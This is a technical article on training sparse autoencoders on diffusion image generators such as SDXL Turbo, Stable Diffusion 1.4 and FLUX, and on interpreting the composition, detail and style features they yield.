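# Sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of diffusion image generators

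## How diffusion image generators work and what a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that helps researchers interpret a larger one. It takes the larger network's activations, the long lists of numbers computed between input and output, and rewrites each list as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. The raw numbers are hard to interpret, but a feature that activates on eyeglasses and little else is easy to label. Researchers can also add or subtract a feature to see how the output changes.

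The method comes from work on language models, where two 2023 papers, by Cunningham and colleagues and by Bricken and colleagues, made it popular. During 2024 several groups scaled it up to much larger language models. In October 2024, *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues), first titled *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*, extended the method to the denoising network of a text-to-image model by training sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator from Stability AI. Earlier that year, Gytis Daujotas had applied a sparse autoencoder to the image embeddings that condition the Kandinsky generator, but not to the generator's internal activations.

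### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. For training, one takes an image $x_0$ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, in a proportion that depends on a time $t$:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

When $t$ is small the picture is almost clean, and at the largest $t$ it is almost all noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise $\epsilon$ from the noisy picture $x_t$ and $t$. Training minimises the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$, averaged over many images, noise samples and times.

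To generate an image, a sampler reverses this process, starting from pure noise. It uses the network to predict the noise, removes part of it, and repeats this on the slightly cleaner result. Each pass is a denoising step. The original method took 1,000 steps, and later samplers reduced that to tens (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*). At any step, solving the mixing formula for $x_0$ gives the network's implied guess at the finished image, $(x_t - \sigma_t \epsilon_\theta)/\alpha_t$, which starts as a blur and sharpens over the steps.

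The model uses the same weights at every step, and only the noisy input and the value of $t$ change. Generating one image therefore produces one set of activations per step, and a feature may mean something different at the last step than at the first.

Most current generators denoise a compressed version of an image instead of its pixels. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, observed that most of the bits in a digital image encode detail that people barely perceive, and that a diffusion model wastes computation on them. They first trained an ordinary compressing autoencoder, whose encoder shrinks an image to a small grid, called the image latent, and whose decoder restores it. They then ran the whole diffusion process on the latent. The decoder runs once, after the last denoising step. In SDXL, the 2023 successor to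 the first Stable Diffusion models, a 1024 × 1024 pixel image with three colour channels becomes a latent of 128 × 128 cells with four channels (*Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward*, 2026), which is 48 times fewer numbers.

### How the prompt gets in

A separate text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, roughly one per word. In the design of Rombach and colleagues these enter the denoising network through cross-attention layers. With $\varphi(z_t)$ for the network's activations at some layer and $\tau(y)$ for the encoded prompt, the layer computes

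$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\; K = W_K\,\tau(y),\; V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

Every position in the picture produces a query, and every word of the prompt produces a key and a value. Comparing a query with the keys gives weights that add up to one, and the position receives the average of the values under those weights. For example, a patch where an ear is forming can draw mostly on the word "dog". Self-attention works the same way, except that the keys and values also come from the picture, which lets distant regions influence each other.

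Cross-attention alone tends to follow the prompt loosely. Classifier-free guidance tightens the link by running the network twice at each step, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\emptyset$, and exaggerating the difference between the two results:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \emptyset) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \emptyset)\big)$$

With $w = 1$ the formula returns the prompted prediction unchanged. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) used $w = 8$ for some of its sample images, which multiplies the prompt's influence by eight and doubles the computation. If a change to the activations shifts both predictions by the same amount, the result shifts by that amount. If only the prompted prediction shifts, the result shifts by $w$ times as much. Adding or removing features in a guided model therefore gives different results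 depending on whether the researcher changes the prompted pass, the unprompted pass or both.

### The U-Net

Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, SDXL and SDXL Turbo all use a U-Net as the denoising network. Its down path shrinks the grid in stages while the vector at each cell grows longer. The grid is smallest at the bottleneck, and the up path enlarges it to its original size. Skip connections carry activations from each stage of the down path to the stage of the same resolution in the up path. They preserve fine spatial detail and let information reach the output without passing through the bottleneck.

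Along these paths, convolutional layers alternate with transformer blocks, which contain self-attention, cross-attention and small fully connected networks called MLPs. Podell and colleagues report that the U-Net has 860 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and 2.6 billion in SDXL. The older U-Net spreads its transformer layers evenly over its levels. SDXL's U-Net has none at the highest resolution, two per block at the next level and ten per block at the lowest. SDXL also takes its prompt vectors from two text encoders, while the older models use one.

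Surkov and colleagues count 11 transformer blocks with cross-attention in SDXL Turbo. Papers name these blocks by location, so down.2.1 is in the down path at level 2, position 1, counting from zero. At that block, a 512 × 512 pixel image is represented as a 16 × 16 grid of cells, each covering a patch 32 pixels wide and holding a vector of 1,280 numbers. A transformer block adds a residual update, equal to its output minus its input, to each vector and passes the sum on. A sparse autoencoder can work on either the running sum or the update of a single block.

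### The transformer of FLUX.1

FLUX.1, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, is a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. It cuts the image latent into a sequence of tokens that stays the same length through every block, so it has no down path or up path. *ReFlex* (2025) reports that the model has 57 blocks, 19 double-stream and 38 single-stream.

In a double-stream block, image tokens and text tokens have separate weights and interact only in a joint attention layer, which *DifFRACT* (2026) describes. The block computes queries, keys and values separately for each stream, joins them into one sequence, runs attention over it, and splits the result back into image and text. Single-stream blocks process both kinds of token with shared weights. The prompt also enters the model as one summary vector that, together with the time $t$, rescales the activations in every block.

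For interpretability, the main difference between FLUX and the U-Net is how they handle text. In the U-Net, the encoded prompt is a fixed input to every cross-attention layer. In FLUX, the text tokens change from block to block along with the image tokens, so there are two streams of activations to study. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on steering FLUX, works mainly in the double-stream blocks because the two streams remain separate there.

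FLUX also has a slightly different training target. The noisy picture lies on a straight line between noise and image, and the network predicts the direction along that line. The loop of repeated passes stays the same.

### Distilled models

Generation is slow because it takes dozens of passes through a network with billions of parameters. Distillation trains a student network to reproduce in a few steps what a trained teacher network does in many. In one early variant, the student learns to match two teacher steps with one of its own. It then becomes the teacher for the next student, and each round halves the number of steps.

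SDXL Turbo was trained with a different procedure, which Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023) describe in *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*. The student starts as a copy of a pretrained U-Net. In training it receives real images at one of four noise levels, the highest of them pure noise, and produces a clean image in a single pass. The training uses two losses. One comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. For the other, the procedure adds fresh noise to the student's image, has the frozen teacher denoise it, and penalises the distance between the student's image and the teacher's version. The trained student generates images in one to four steps and needs no classifier-free guidance. The pretrained start was essential, because a student with random initial weights collapsed, scoring 293.6 against 20.6 on FID, a measure of the distance between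 generated and real images on which lower is better. Since SDXL Turbo is SDXL's own network after further training, it is less surprising that features learned on one also work on the other, as Surkov and colleagues report.

Guidance distillation removes the second pass but keeps the number of steps the same. The student receives the guidance strength $w$ as an extra input and learns to output the guided prediction directly. Black Forest Labs distilled FLUX.1 dev this way from its larger FLUX.1 pro, according to *NanoFLUX* (2026). Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* that dev still needs 20 or more steps, while FLUX.1 schnell, whose steps were distilled, can produce an image in one.

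| Model | Network | Parameters | Usual steps | Passes per step | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4/1.5 | U-Net | 860 million | about 50 | 2 | none |
| SDXL | U-Net | 2.6 billion | 20–50 | 2 | none |
| SDXL Turbo | U-Net | as SDXL | 1–4 | 1 | steps |
| FLUX.1 schnell | transformer | 12 billion | 1–4 | 1 | steps |
| FLUX.1 dev | transformer | 12 billion | 20 or more | 1 | guidance |

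A one-step model is convenient to interpret, since each picture leaves a single set of activations.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Individual neurons, the entries of a network's activation vectors, are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to interpret a neuron by collecting the images for which its activation is large and looking for what they share.

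The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but for a great many nearly perpendicular ones. Surkov and colleagues cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which implies that there are at least $\exp(d\varepsilon^2/8)$ unit vectors whose pairwise dot products are at most $\varepsilon$. For the 1,280 dimensions of an SDXL Turbo block and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, that is about 1.8 million vectors. Directions that overlap slightly interfere with each other when both are active, so superposition works only if few concepts are present in any one input.

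The lemma proves that the room exists, but it doesn't show whether a trained image generator uses it. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) calls superposition the core assumption behind sparse autoencoders, and it is still an assumption for image generators. The evidence for it is mostly indirect, in that autoencoders built on the assumption find readable features.

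### The sparse autoencoder

Let $h$ be an activation vector of length $d$. A sparse autoencoder has $n_f$ features, usually several times more than $d$; the ratio $n_f/d$ is the expansion factor. The encoder computes one activation for each feature, and the decoder uses these activations to rebuild the vector:

$$s = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{act}})\big), \qquad h' = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b_{\text{pre}}$$

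The matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{act}}$ are learned. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the feature vector of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. So $h'$ is a sum of at most $k$ feature vectors, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant offset.

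A toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Take a layer with four neurons and a dictionary of six features, and suppose that three of them have these feature vectors, each of length 1:

- fur: (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0)
- red: (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0)
- shadow: (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8)

Suppose the activation vector at one cell of the picture is (9, 18, 11, 4). This equals 15 × fur + 10 × red + 5 × shadow, or (9, 12, 0, 0) + (0, 6, 8, 0) + (0, 0, 3, 4). The second neuron's value is 18, of which 12 comes from fur and 6 from red, but this split can't be worked out from that neuron alone. Suppose the encoder produces the six scores 15, 10, 5, 1.2, 0.4 and −2. With $k = 3$, TopK keeps the three highest scores, and the decoder (with its offset at zero) returns the vector exactly. With $k = 2$, shadow is removed and the decoder returns (9, 18, 8, 0). The squared error is 25, which is a little under 5 per cent of the original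 vector's squared length of 542.

In practice, reconstructions are never exact. Researchers report the explained variance, which is the share of the variation across a large set of activations that the reconstructions reproduce. Raising $k$ increases it, but more features then fire on each vector, and Shabalin and colleagues warn that the features may become harder to interpret.

Training adjusts both matrices to minimise the squared error $\|h - h'\|^2$ over millions of activation vectors. Instead of using the TopK rule, earlier sparse autoencoders penalised the size of the activations, which only indirectly controls how many features fire. The TopK version, which Gao and colleagues popularised on language models in 2024, lets the researcher fix that number in advance. Many trainers add another loss term to revive dead features, the ones that almost never fire.

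This objective rewards an accurate sum with few terms, regardless of what the features mean. A person or a vision-language model adds a label such as "fur" afterwards by looking at the images on which the feature is most active. In an image generator, the autoencoder runs separately on every cell of the grid with the same weights, so each feature also yields a map of where in the picture it is active.

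## Training a sparse autoencoder on U-Net activations

Surkov and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) developed a method for training sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, and Tinaz and colleagues then adapted the method to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Researchers choose a transformer block, record what it adds to the activations while the model generates images, split the recordings into vectors, and train the autoencoder on those vectors. Each step limits what the learned features can represent.

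### Choosing the blocks

To find the most influential of SDXL Turbo's 11 cross-attention blocks, Surkov and colleagues removed each block's contribution in turn and looked at how the images changed. The four blocks with the largest effects were near the bottleneck: down.2.1, mid.0, up.0.0 and up.0.1. SDXL users already called down.2.1 the "composition" block and up.0.1 the "style" block. Removing mid.0 or up.0.0 had subtler effects. The researchers compared the images by eye and used only five prompts, so they could have missed a block that matters mainly for one kind of content, such as lettering.

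### Why the update and not the running sum

With $D^{in}$ and $D^{out}$ for the grids of vectors that enter and leave a block, the autoencoder trains on the residual update at each position $(i, j)$ of the grid:

$$\Delta D_{ij} = D^{out}_{ij} - D^{in}_{ij}$$

The update is the sum of everything that the block's ten transformer layers write.

Researchers often train sparse autoencoders for language models on the running sum. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper whose training method Surkov and colleagues follow, used the running sum three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through GPT-4. The running sum is useful for finding out what the model represents at that depth, but less so for finding out what one block does, because it also includes the outputs of all earlier layers.

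Suppose the toy vector from the previous section, (9, 18, 11, 4), is the running sum after some block, and its fur part, (9, 12, 0, 0), was already there when the block began. The block's update is then (0, 6, 11, 4). An autoencoder trained on the running sum would activate features for fur, red and shadow, while one trained on the update would activate only those for red and shadow, which this block added. A block can also remove something. Feature activations can't be negative, so removing fur needs a separate feature whose vector points in the opposite direction.

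Training on the update also lets a researcher replace one block's update with something else, such as its reconstruction or a single feature, and leave the rest of the running sum alone. For steering, the arithmetic is the same whether a vector is added to the update or to the running sum, because the block adds its update to that sum. However, information that passes through the block unchanged never shows up in the features, even if the block relied on it.

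### From prompts to training vectors

Surkov and colleagues collected their training data by having SDXL Turbo generate images from 1.5 million prompts, using a single denoising step for each. The prompts came from LAION-COCO, a collection of machine-written captions for images from the web. Many of the captions describe products or stock photographs, such as "A white ceiling fan with three blades." An autoencoder trained on this data is unlikely to learn features for things that such captions rarely mention.

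At each of the four blocks, one image yields a 16 × 16 grid of 256 vectors, each of length 1,280. For 1.5 million images, each block yields 384 million vectors, which would fill about a terabyte at two bytes per number.

One autoencoder serves all 256 positions. It has 5,120 features, an expansion factor of 4, so its two matrices and offsets contain about 13.1 million parameters. Training a separate autoencoder for each position would require about 3.4 billion parameters in total, more than SDXL's entire U-Net.

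The 384 million vectors are not fully separate examples. Vectors from one image resemble each other, and self-attention has already mixed information between them, so the vector at one position can describe things elsewhere in the image. The vectors also contain information about their position, although the autoencoder receives no coordinates. Surkov and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the row and column from the input to each block, with at least 95 per cent accuracy.

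### The loss

Ideally, training would minimise the reconstruction error plus a price $\lambda$ for every feature that fires:

$$\min \sum_i \|h_i - h'_i\|_2^2 + \lambda \|s_i\|_0$$

Here $h_i$ is a training vector, $h'_i$ is its reconstruction, and $\|s_i\|_0$ is the number of non-zero activations. Gradient descent can't minimise this number because it changes in jumps, so earlier autoencoders penalised the sum of the activations instead. Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty shrinks every positive activation towards zero, including those that were already the right size. The TopK rule makes the second term unnecessary.

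TopK leaves another problem. Only the $k$ winning features take part in the reconstruction, so only they receive a correction from the reconstruction error. A feature that stops winning stops learning. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of features died when they did nothing about it. Their remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead features on the side, and Surkov and colleagues write the full loss for one vector as

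$$L(h, h') = \|h - h'\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|h - h'_{\text{aux}}\|_2^2, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{32}$$

where $h'_{\text{aux}}$ is a reconstruction made only from the top 256 dead features. A feature counts as dead if it has stayed at zero for the last 10 million training vectors, which is as many positions as there are in about 39,000 images.

This formula differs from the original by Gao and colleagues, in which the dead features model the reconstruction error. Tinaz and colleagues write that loss as $\|e - \hat e\|_2^2$, where $e = h - h'$ and $\hat e$ is the dead features' reconstruction of $e$. In the toy example with $k = 2$, the live features return (9, 18, 8, 0), leaving an error of (0, 0, 3, 4). A dead feature pointing along shadow could reproduce that error exactly, so the original loss would reward it for learning what the live features miss. In the formula printed for SDXL Turbo,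 the dead features' target is the whole vector, which would also pull them towards fur and red, directions that live features already cover. Surkov and colleagues say they follow Gao's method, so the difference may be only notational, but anyone who reimplements the recipe from the formula should know about it.

The other settings also follow the language-model work. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder, so each feature at first detects the same direction it writes. After every training step, the trainer rescales each feature vector to length 1 so that the activation alone measures how much of the feature is present. The optimiser is Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001. The batch size is 4,096 vectors, and one pass through the data takes 93,750 batches. Surkov and colleagues found no dead features at the end of training. Gao's largest autoencoder had 7 per cent dead features,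 but it was about 3,000 times wider, with 16 million features.

### What one image becomes

The update of one block for one image consists of 16 × 16 × 1,280 = 327,680 numbers, nearly all non-zero. With $k = 10$, the encoder leaves at most ten non-zero activations at each position, or at most 2,560 for the whole image, which is one for every 128 original numbers. With $k = 160$, the largest value Surkov and colleagues used, it leaves up to 40,960, or one for every eight.

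The saving is smaller than it appears, because each activation must be stored with a record of which of the 5,120 features it belongs to. Still, a person can read through ten labelled features per patch. At 160 per patch, nobody reads the full list, so researchers have to rank the features and look at the top few.

### What the reconstruction loses

Surkov and colleagues measured the explained variance for six combinations of $k$ and dictionary size, and how much the reconstruction changes the image. They generated images from 100 random prompts, regenerated them with one block's update replaced by its reconstruction, and compared the two versions with LPIPS. Each cell below gives the explained variance in per cent, followed by the LPIPS score, where 0 means no visible change.

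| k | Features | down.2.1 | mid.0 | up.0.0 | up.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 640 | 56.0 / 0.34 | 43.4 / 0.20 | 44.8 / 0.23 | 50.3 / 0.21 |
| 5 | 5,120 | 67.8 / 0.30 | 50.8 / 0.18 | 57.2 / 0.20 | 59.5 / 0.18 |
| 10 | 640 | 62.8 / 0.29 | 51.5 / 0.18 | 52.5 / 0.19 | 58.7 / 0.16 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 73.7 / 0.26 | 58.8 / 0.16 | 64.2 / 0.16 | 67.1 / 0.15 |
| 20 | 640 | 69.9 / 0.23 | 60.0 / 0.15 | 60.9 / 0.15 | 66.7 / 0.12 |
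| 20 | 5,120 | 78.8 / 0.22 | 66.5 / 0.13 | 70.6 / 0.13 | 74.2 / 0.11 |

Doubling $k$ raises the explained variance by 5 to 9 percentage points. Going from 640 to 5,120 features raises it by 6 to 13 points, but a 640-feature dictionary is very small, with half as many features as the activation vector has dimensions. We can therefore infer little from this gain about the effect of using 10,000 or 40,000 features.

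With $k = 10$ and 5,120 features, the features leave between a quarter and two fifths of the variance unexplained. The reconstruction is best at down.2.1, yet replacing that block's update with its reconstruction harms the image most, probably because the block influences the whole layout and a small error can shift or reshape objects. The average pixel changed by 65 out of a possible 765, compared with 40 to 44 for the other three blocks. In the ten example images for down.2.1, the scenes remain recognisable, and Surkov and colleagues call the deviations minor.

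They are minor next to the image as a whole, though they can be large next to an edit. In a separate test, Surkov and colleagues took mid.0 features and added five times their own activation to the update. This changed pixels by about 33 on average at most. Replacing mid.0's update with its reconstruction changes them by 44, so an edit made by encoding, changing one feature and decoding again could easily drown in the reconstruction error. The images in the two tests differ, which makes this a rough comparison, but it supports the way the researchers edit. They leave the original update in place and add to it:

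$$\Delta D'_{ij} = \Delta D_{ij} + \beta\, s_{ij}\, f$$

Here $f$ is the feature vector, $s_{ij}$ is the feature's activation at that position and $\beta$ is the strength. The edit doesn't change the part of $\Delta D_{ij}$ that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Tinaz and colleagues also add and subtract feature vectors directly to preserve this part.

The table also shows that explained variance does not reliably predict image quality when $k$ changes. The autoencoder with 640 features and $k = 20$ explains less variance than the one with 5,120 features and $k = 10$ in three of the four blocks, but it alters the images less in all four. Gao and colleagues found a consistent relation between reconstruction error and the damage to a language model's predictions when they held $k$ fixed and varied only the dictionary size, but in some cases the relation did not hold when $k$ changed.

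### Choosing k

A high $k$ gives better reconstructions, so any argument for a low $k$ must rest on how interpretable the features are. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$ could reconstruct perfectly by giving every possible vector its own feature, but it would reveal nothing about the activations.

In tests on language models, raising the number of active features, $k$, had mixed effects. Simple descriptions of when a feature fires became less accurate, but features recovered known concepts such as sentiment better, up to a point, and switching off one feature had a narrower effect on the output. At $k = 512$ on GPT-2 small, whose vectors have 768 entries, the results got worse, and many features fired almost all the time. For vectors of length 1,280, $k = 160$ is well below that range, but the GPT-2 results don't show where the decline begins in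 an image generator.

With a fixed $k$, every position gets the same number of active features, however much detail it contains. Tinaz and colleagues noticed features that fire only in particular corners or along the edges of the image, whatever the picture shows. They suspect that when the autoencoder can't find $k$ meaningful features, it fills the remaining slots with these to reduce the error. Surkov and colleagues found similar features in mid.0, including one that is mostly active on the image border, and interpreted them as a sign that the block encodes spatial location. Linear classifiers can recover positions from the activations, so the information is present, which supports this interpretation at least in part. Training autoencoders on the same block with several values of $k$ would help decide between the two explanations, because features that only fill spare slots should become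 rarer as $k$ falls.

Surkov and colleagues chose $k = 10$ for their first autoencoders as a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The heatmaps, the example edits and the descriptions of what each block does come from these autoencoders, described in the captions as "our first working SAE's". The results on RIEBench, their image-editing benchmark, come from autoencoders with $k = 160$, which have different dictionaries. For example, feature 4539 of down.2.1 in the $k = 10$ dictionary fires on the sloth in a test image, but feature 4539 in the $k = 160$ dictionary may be unrelated. Evidence that the $k = 10$ features are easy to interpret therefore doesn't automatically apply to the $k = 160$ features used for the benchmark edits. The reconstruction errors in the table are also probably higher than those at $k = 160$.

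### The same recipe on Stable Diffusion 1.4

Tinaz and colleagues kept the residual update, the 5,120 features, the batch size, the learning rate and the constants of the auxiliary loss, but changed the model and how they collected data. They generated images from 200,000 LAION-COCO prompts in 50 steps with a guidance strength of 7.5, and recorded activations from both the prompted and unprompted passes at the first, middle and last steps.

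They recorded activations from the bottleneck and the nearest block on either side of it. They trained a separate autoencoder for each of the 18 combinations of block, step and pass, once with $k = 10$ and once with $k = 20$. The two outer blocks have a 16 × 16 grid and gave 51.2 million vectors per autoencoder, while the bottleneck has an 8 × 8 grid and gave 12.8 million. Training on one graphics card took about an hour for an outer block and 20 minutes for the bottleneck. At that speed, the 384 million vectors of the SDXL Turbo recipe would take seven or eight hours per block, so training time is a minor obstacle compared with storage.

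The explained variance at $k = 10$, in per cent, was as follows:

| Block | Pass | First step | Middle step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down path | prompted | 51.7 | 37.6 | 36.6 |
| Down path | unprompted | 58.6 | 36.9 | 36.4 |
| Bottleneck | prompted | 56.4 | 50.9 | 50.5 |
| Bottleneck | unprompted | 65.7 | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Up path | prompted | 57.7 | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Up path | unprompted | 71.4 | 45.3 | 44.0 |

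With $k = 20$ every figure rises by 6 to 9 points. Reconstruction is easiest at the first step in every block, and at that step the unprompted pass is easier to reconstruct than the prompted one. Tinaz and colleagues found this surprising because they expected the prompted activations to be more meaningful. A plausible explanation is that at the first step of an unprompted pass the input is pure noise and the prompt is always empty, so the activations differ from image to image only through the noise. Later, when the difference between the passes almost disappears, the input already contains a partly formed picture shaped by the prompt, and both passes have to represent it.

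SDXL Turbo's single step also begins from pure noise, so the fairest comparison is with Stable Diffusion 1.4's prompted pass at the first step. In that pass, the down-path block of Stable Diffusion 1.4 reaches 51.7 per cent, compared with 73.7 per cent for down.2.1 in SDXL Turbo at the same $k$ and dictionary size. At the bottleneck the figures are nearly equal, at 56.4 and 58.8 per cent respectively. These figures can't show whether a distilled model is easier to decompose, because the models differ and so does the amount of training data, by a factor of 7.5 for the down-path blocks.

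Tinaz and colleagues used separate autoencoders to study each stage of denoising with features fitted to it. Features from different steps don't automatically correspond to each other, however, because each autoencoder learns its own dictionary. To follow a concept such as "cartoon" through the process, they had to search other steps for features whose labels had similar word embeddings.

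## Composition, detail and style features in the blocks of SDXL Turbo

Surkov and colleagues studied four blocks and propose, as a preliminary hypothesis, that down.2.1 sets the overall composition, mid.0 encodes low-level semantics, up.0.0 adds local detail, and up.0.1 fills in colour, texture and style. The evidence is fairly good for up.0.1, conflicting for down.2.1 and poor for mid.0.

### Switching off one block at a time

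SDXL Turbo has 11 cross-attention blocks. The six around the bottleneck contain ten transformer layers each, and the other five, at a finer resolution, contain two each. Switching a block off means skipping its update, so the activations pass through unchanged. The test prompts included an astronaut riding a pig on the moon and a subway carriage with frogs on the seats.

Removing down.2.1 changed the whole picture, including the framing and the size and orientation of objects. Removing up.0.1 took away most of the images' colour and texture. Removing up.0.0 took away local details but left the composition mostly intact. Removing mid.0 also had an effect, but the researchers found it hard to describe.

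These results depend partly on each block's size and position. The four blocks with the largest effects have ten layers each, making up 40 of the network's 70, so removing one takes away far more computation than removing a two-layer block. There are 46 layers after down.2.1, compared with 16 after up.0.1. A change at down.2.1 can spread through the bottleneck and the entire up path, which may partly explain why it rearranges the picture while a change at up.0.1 mostly recolours it.

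Surkov and colleagues cite a 2024 video tutorial on style transfer by Matteo Spinelli for the older nicknames of down.2.1 (the "composition" block) and up.0.1 (the "style" block).

### The features behind a professor sloth

Ablating a block shows what it does as a whole. To see which features are involved, Surkov and colleagues generated an image from a prompt asking for a cinematic picture of a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue, and took the nine features with the highest average activation in each block. For each feature, they made a heatmap of where it is active and collected other images that activate it strongly. They also changed each feature's strength and, for two of the blocks, turned it on with an empty prompt.

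To change the strength, they added or subtracted six times the feature's own activation at every position. They describe the subtraction as turning the feature off, but a strength of −1 would do that, and −6 leaves the feature at minus five times its original activation. If the toy feature "red" from the first section had an activation of 10 at some position, the edit would change it to −50. The image therefore shows the effect of pushing the model away from the feature, which can look quite different from the effect of removing the feature.

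In the empty-prompt test, they discard the block's own update and write a single feature at every position:

$$D^{out}_{ij} = D^{in}_{ij} + \gamma\, k\, \mu\, f$$

Here $f$ is the feature vector, $\mu$ is the feature's average activation when it fires, and $\gamma$ adjusts the strength. The factor $k$, which is 10 in these autoencoders, makes up for the absence of the other features that would normally be active at the same position. The remaining blocks still run, so the picture also contains whatever they produce from an empty prompt. With the noise used here, they produce something like a painting of green and brown countryside.

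**down.2.1.** Several of the nine features match phrases in the prompt. Feature 4539 fires on the sloth, and subtracting it removes the animal's face, which looks like 3D animation. Subtracting 567 removes people from the background, subtracting 1674 removes strings of lights, and subtracting 4608 removes tents and umbrellas. Subtracting 4751 gives the sloth a different kind of suit. Feature 2881 also fires on the suit, but the images that activate it most show costumed characters in festive scenes, so a label based only on the heatmap would have been wrong. Activating these features with an empty prompt often creates the things they fire on.

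Most of these features represent objects, and none represents a layout such as "large figure on the left", so the word "composition" describes the block's effect on the picture better than what its features mean. The same dictionary also contains features that most people would call styles, such as feature 4998, which fires on cartoon bees and cartoon bears, and feature 4074, which fires on anime characters.

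**up.0.1.** Few of these features match a phrase in the prompt. Features 500, 1700 and 2727 relate to light and shadow, 2314 to the texture of animal hair, and 1295, 2341 and 4238 to the glow of background lights. Adding a feature often has the opposite effect to subtracting it. For example, feature 3936 shifts colours towards orange when amplified and towards blue when subtracted, as one would expect if the edit pushes past zero along a colour direction. When switched on everywhere with an empty prompt, the features produce texture-like images. In a separate demonstration, the researchers painted several features onto small areas of one picture, one after another, and the rest of the picture barely changed.

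Feature 4955, from the same dictionary, is an example of a texture feature. The images that activate it most share a pattern but show different subjects, including an African wild dog, a woman in a leopard-print top and an ottoman covered in brown and white fur.

Features in the up.0.0 block mostly fire on parts of things, such as a lower animal jaw (feature 153), buttons on a suit (775), collars (1550) and the upper part of a tent (5005). Adding or subtracting them had the expected effect for six of the nine tested. On an empty prompt, they produced abstract images that Surkov and colleagues couldn't relate to anything else they knew about the features. The researchers think these features need suitable features in the neighbouring blocks to work. Feature 1941, for example, adds ears to a cat or a pirate when someone paints it where ears belong.

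In the heatmaps for **mid.0**, feature 4755 fires on the bottom right of faces, 4235 on the left of animal faces, 3067 on necks and 5102 along the left edge of the main object. Feature 3018 has no clear meaning. Editing any of these features changes the image very little. Surkov and colleagues say in one place that the block encodes more abstract concepts and in another that it encodes low-level semantics, which is hard to reconcile. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, a method for removing concepts from image generators, nevertheless list low-level semantics as the role that the analysis identified for mid.0.

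The features in this case study were the most active for a single prompt. Surkov and colleagues also show the first six and last six features of each dictionary, effectively a random sample because the numbering is arbitrary. The division between blocks looks less clear in that sample. Three of the twelve mid.0 features respond to images of ceiling fans, kitchens and car dashboards, which are as object-like as anything in down.2.1. In up.0.1, feature 5118 responds to images of open books and 5119 to images of rings. The captions describe whole images, not the regions where a feature fired, so the ring feature may respond to the glitter of metal instead.

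### Texture, colour and reach

Surkov and colleagues then tested the roles on larger samples of features. For texture, they generated the empty-prompt image for each feature and measured the image's CLIP similarity to the word "texture". They reasoned that if a feature encodes a colour, the pixels where it fires should be similar in colour. They computed the average colour of those pixels over ten images, weighted by the feature's activation, and then the pixels' average distance from that colour. The distance is the sum of the differences in red, green and blue, so its maximum is 765.

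| Source of the images | Texture score | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 features | 0.16 | 86.2 |
| mid.0 features | 0.14 | 84.7 |
| up.0.0 features | 0.18 | 86.3 |
| up.0.1 features | 0.20 | 73.8 |
| Random images | 0.13 | 90.7 |
| Real images of textures | 0.18 | not measured |

The up.0.1 features have the highest texture score and the smallest colour distance, as the hypothesis predicts. But the texture test is weak, because up.0.1 features score higher than real images of textures, and up.0.0 features score the same as real textures even though the images that activate them have no visible connection to texture. Activating a detail feature at every position, with no object to attach it to, produces an abstract pattern, and the score doesn't distinguish this pattern from a texture that the feature actually represents.

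The colour result is harder to explain away, but the effect is modest. The distance for up.0.1 is 13 per cent below the next lowest, for mid.0, while individual features within a block vary by about 15 to 20 points around the average, so many up.0.1 features must be no more colour-specific than features in other blocks. A feature for tiger stripes would count against the hypothesis, because it fires on orange and black together.

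A third test measures how far an edit's effect reaches. In images that strongly activate a feature, the researchers added or subtracted a multiple of its activation and measured how much the pixels changed inside and outside the region where the feature is active. They conclude that up.0.0 and up.0.1 features act mainly inside that region.

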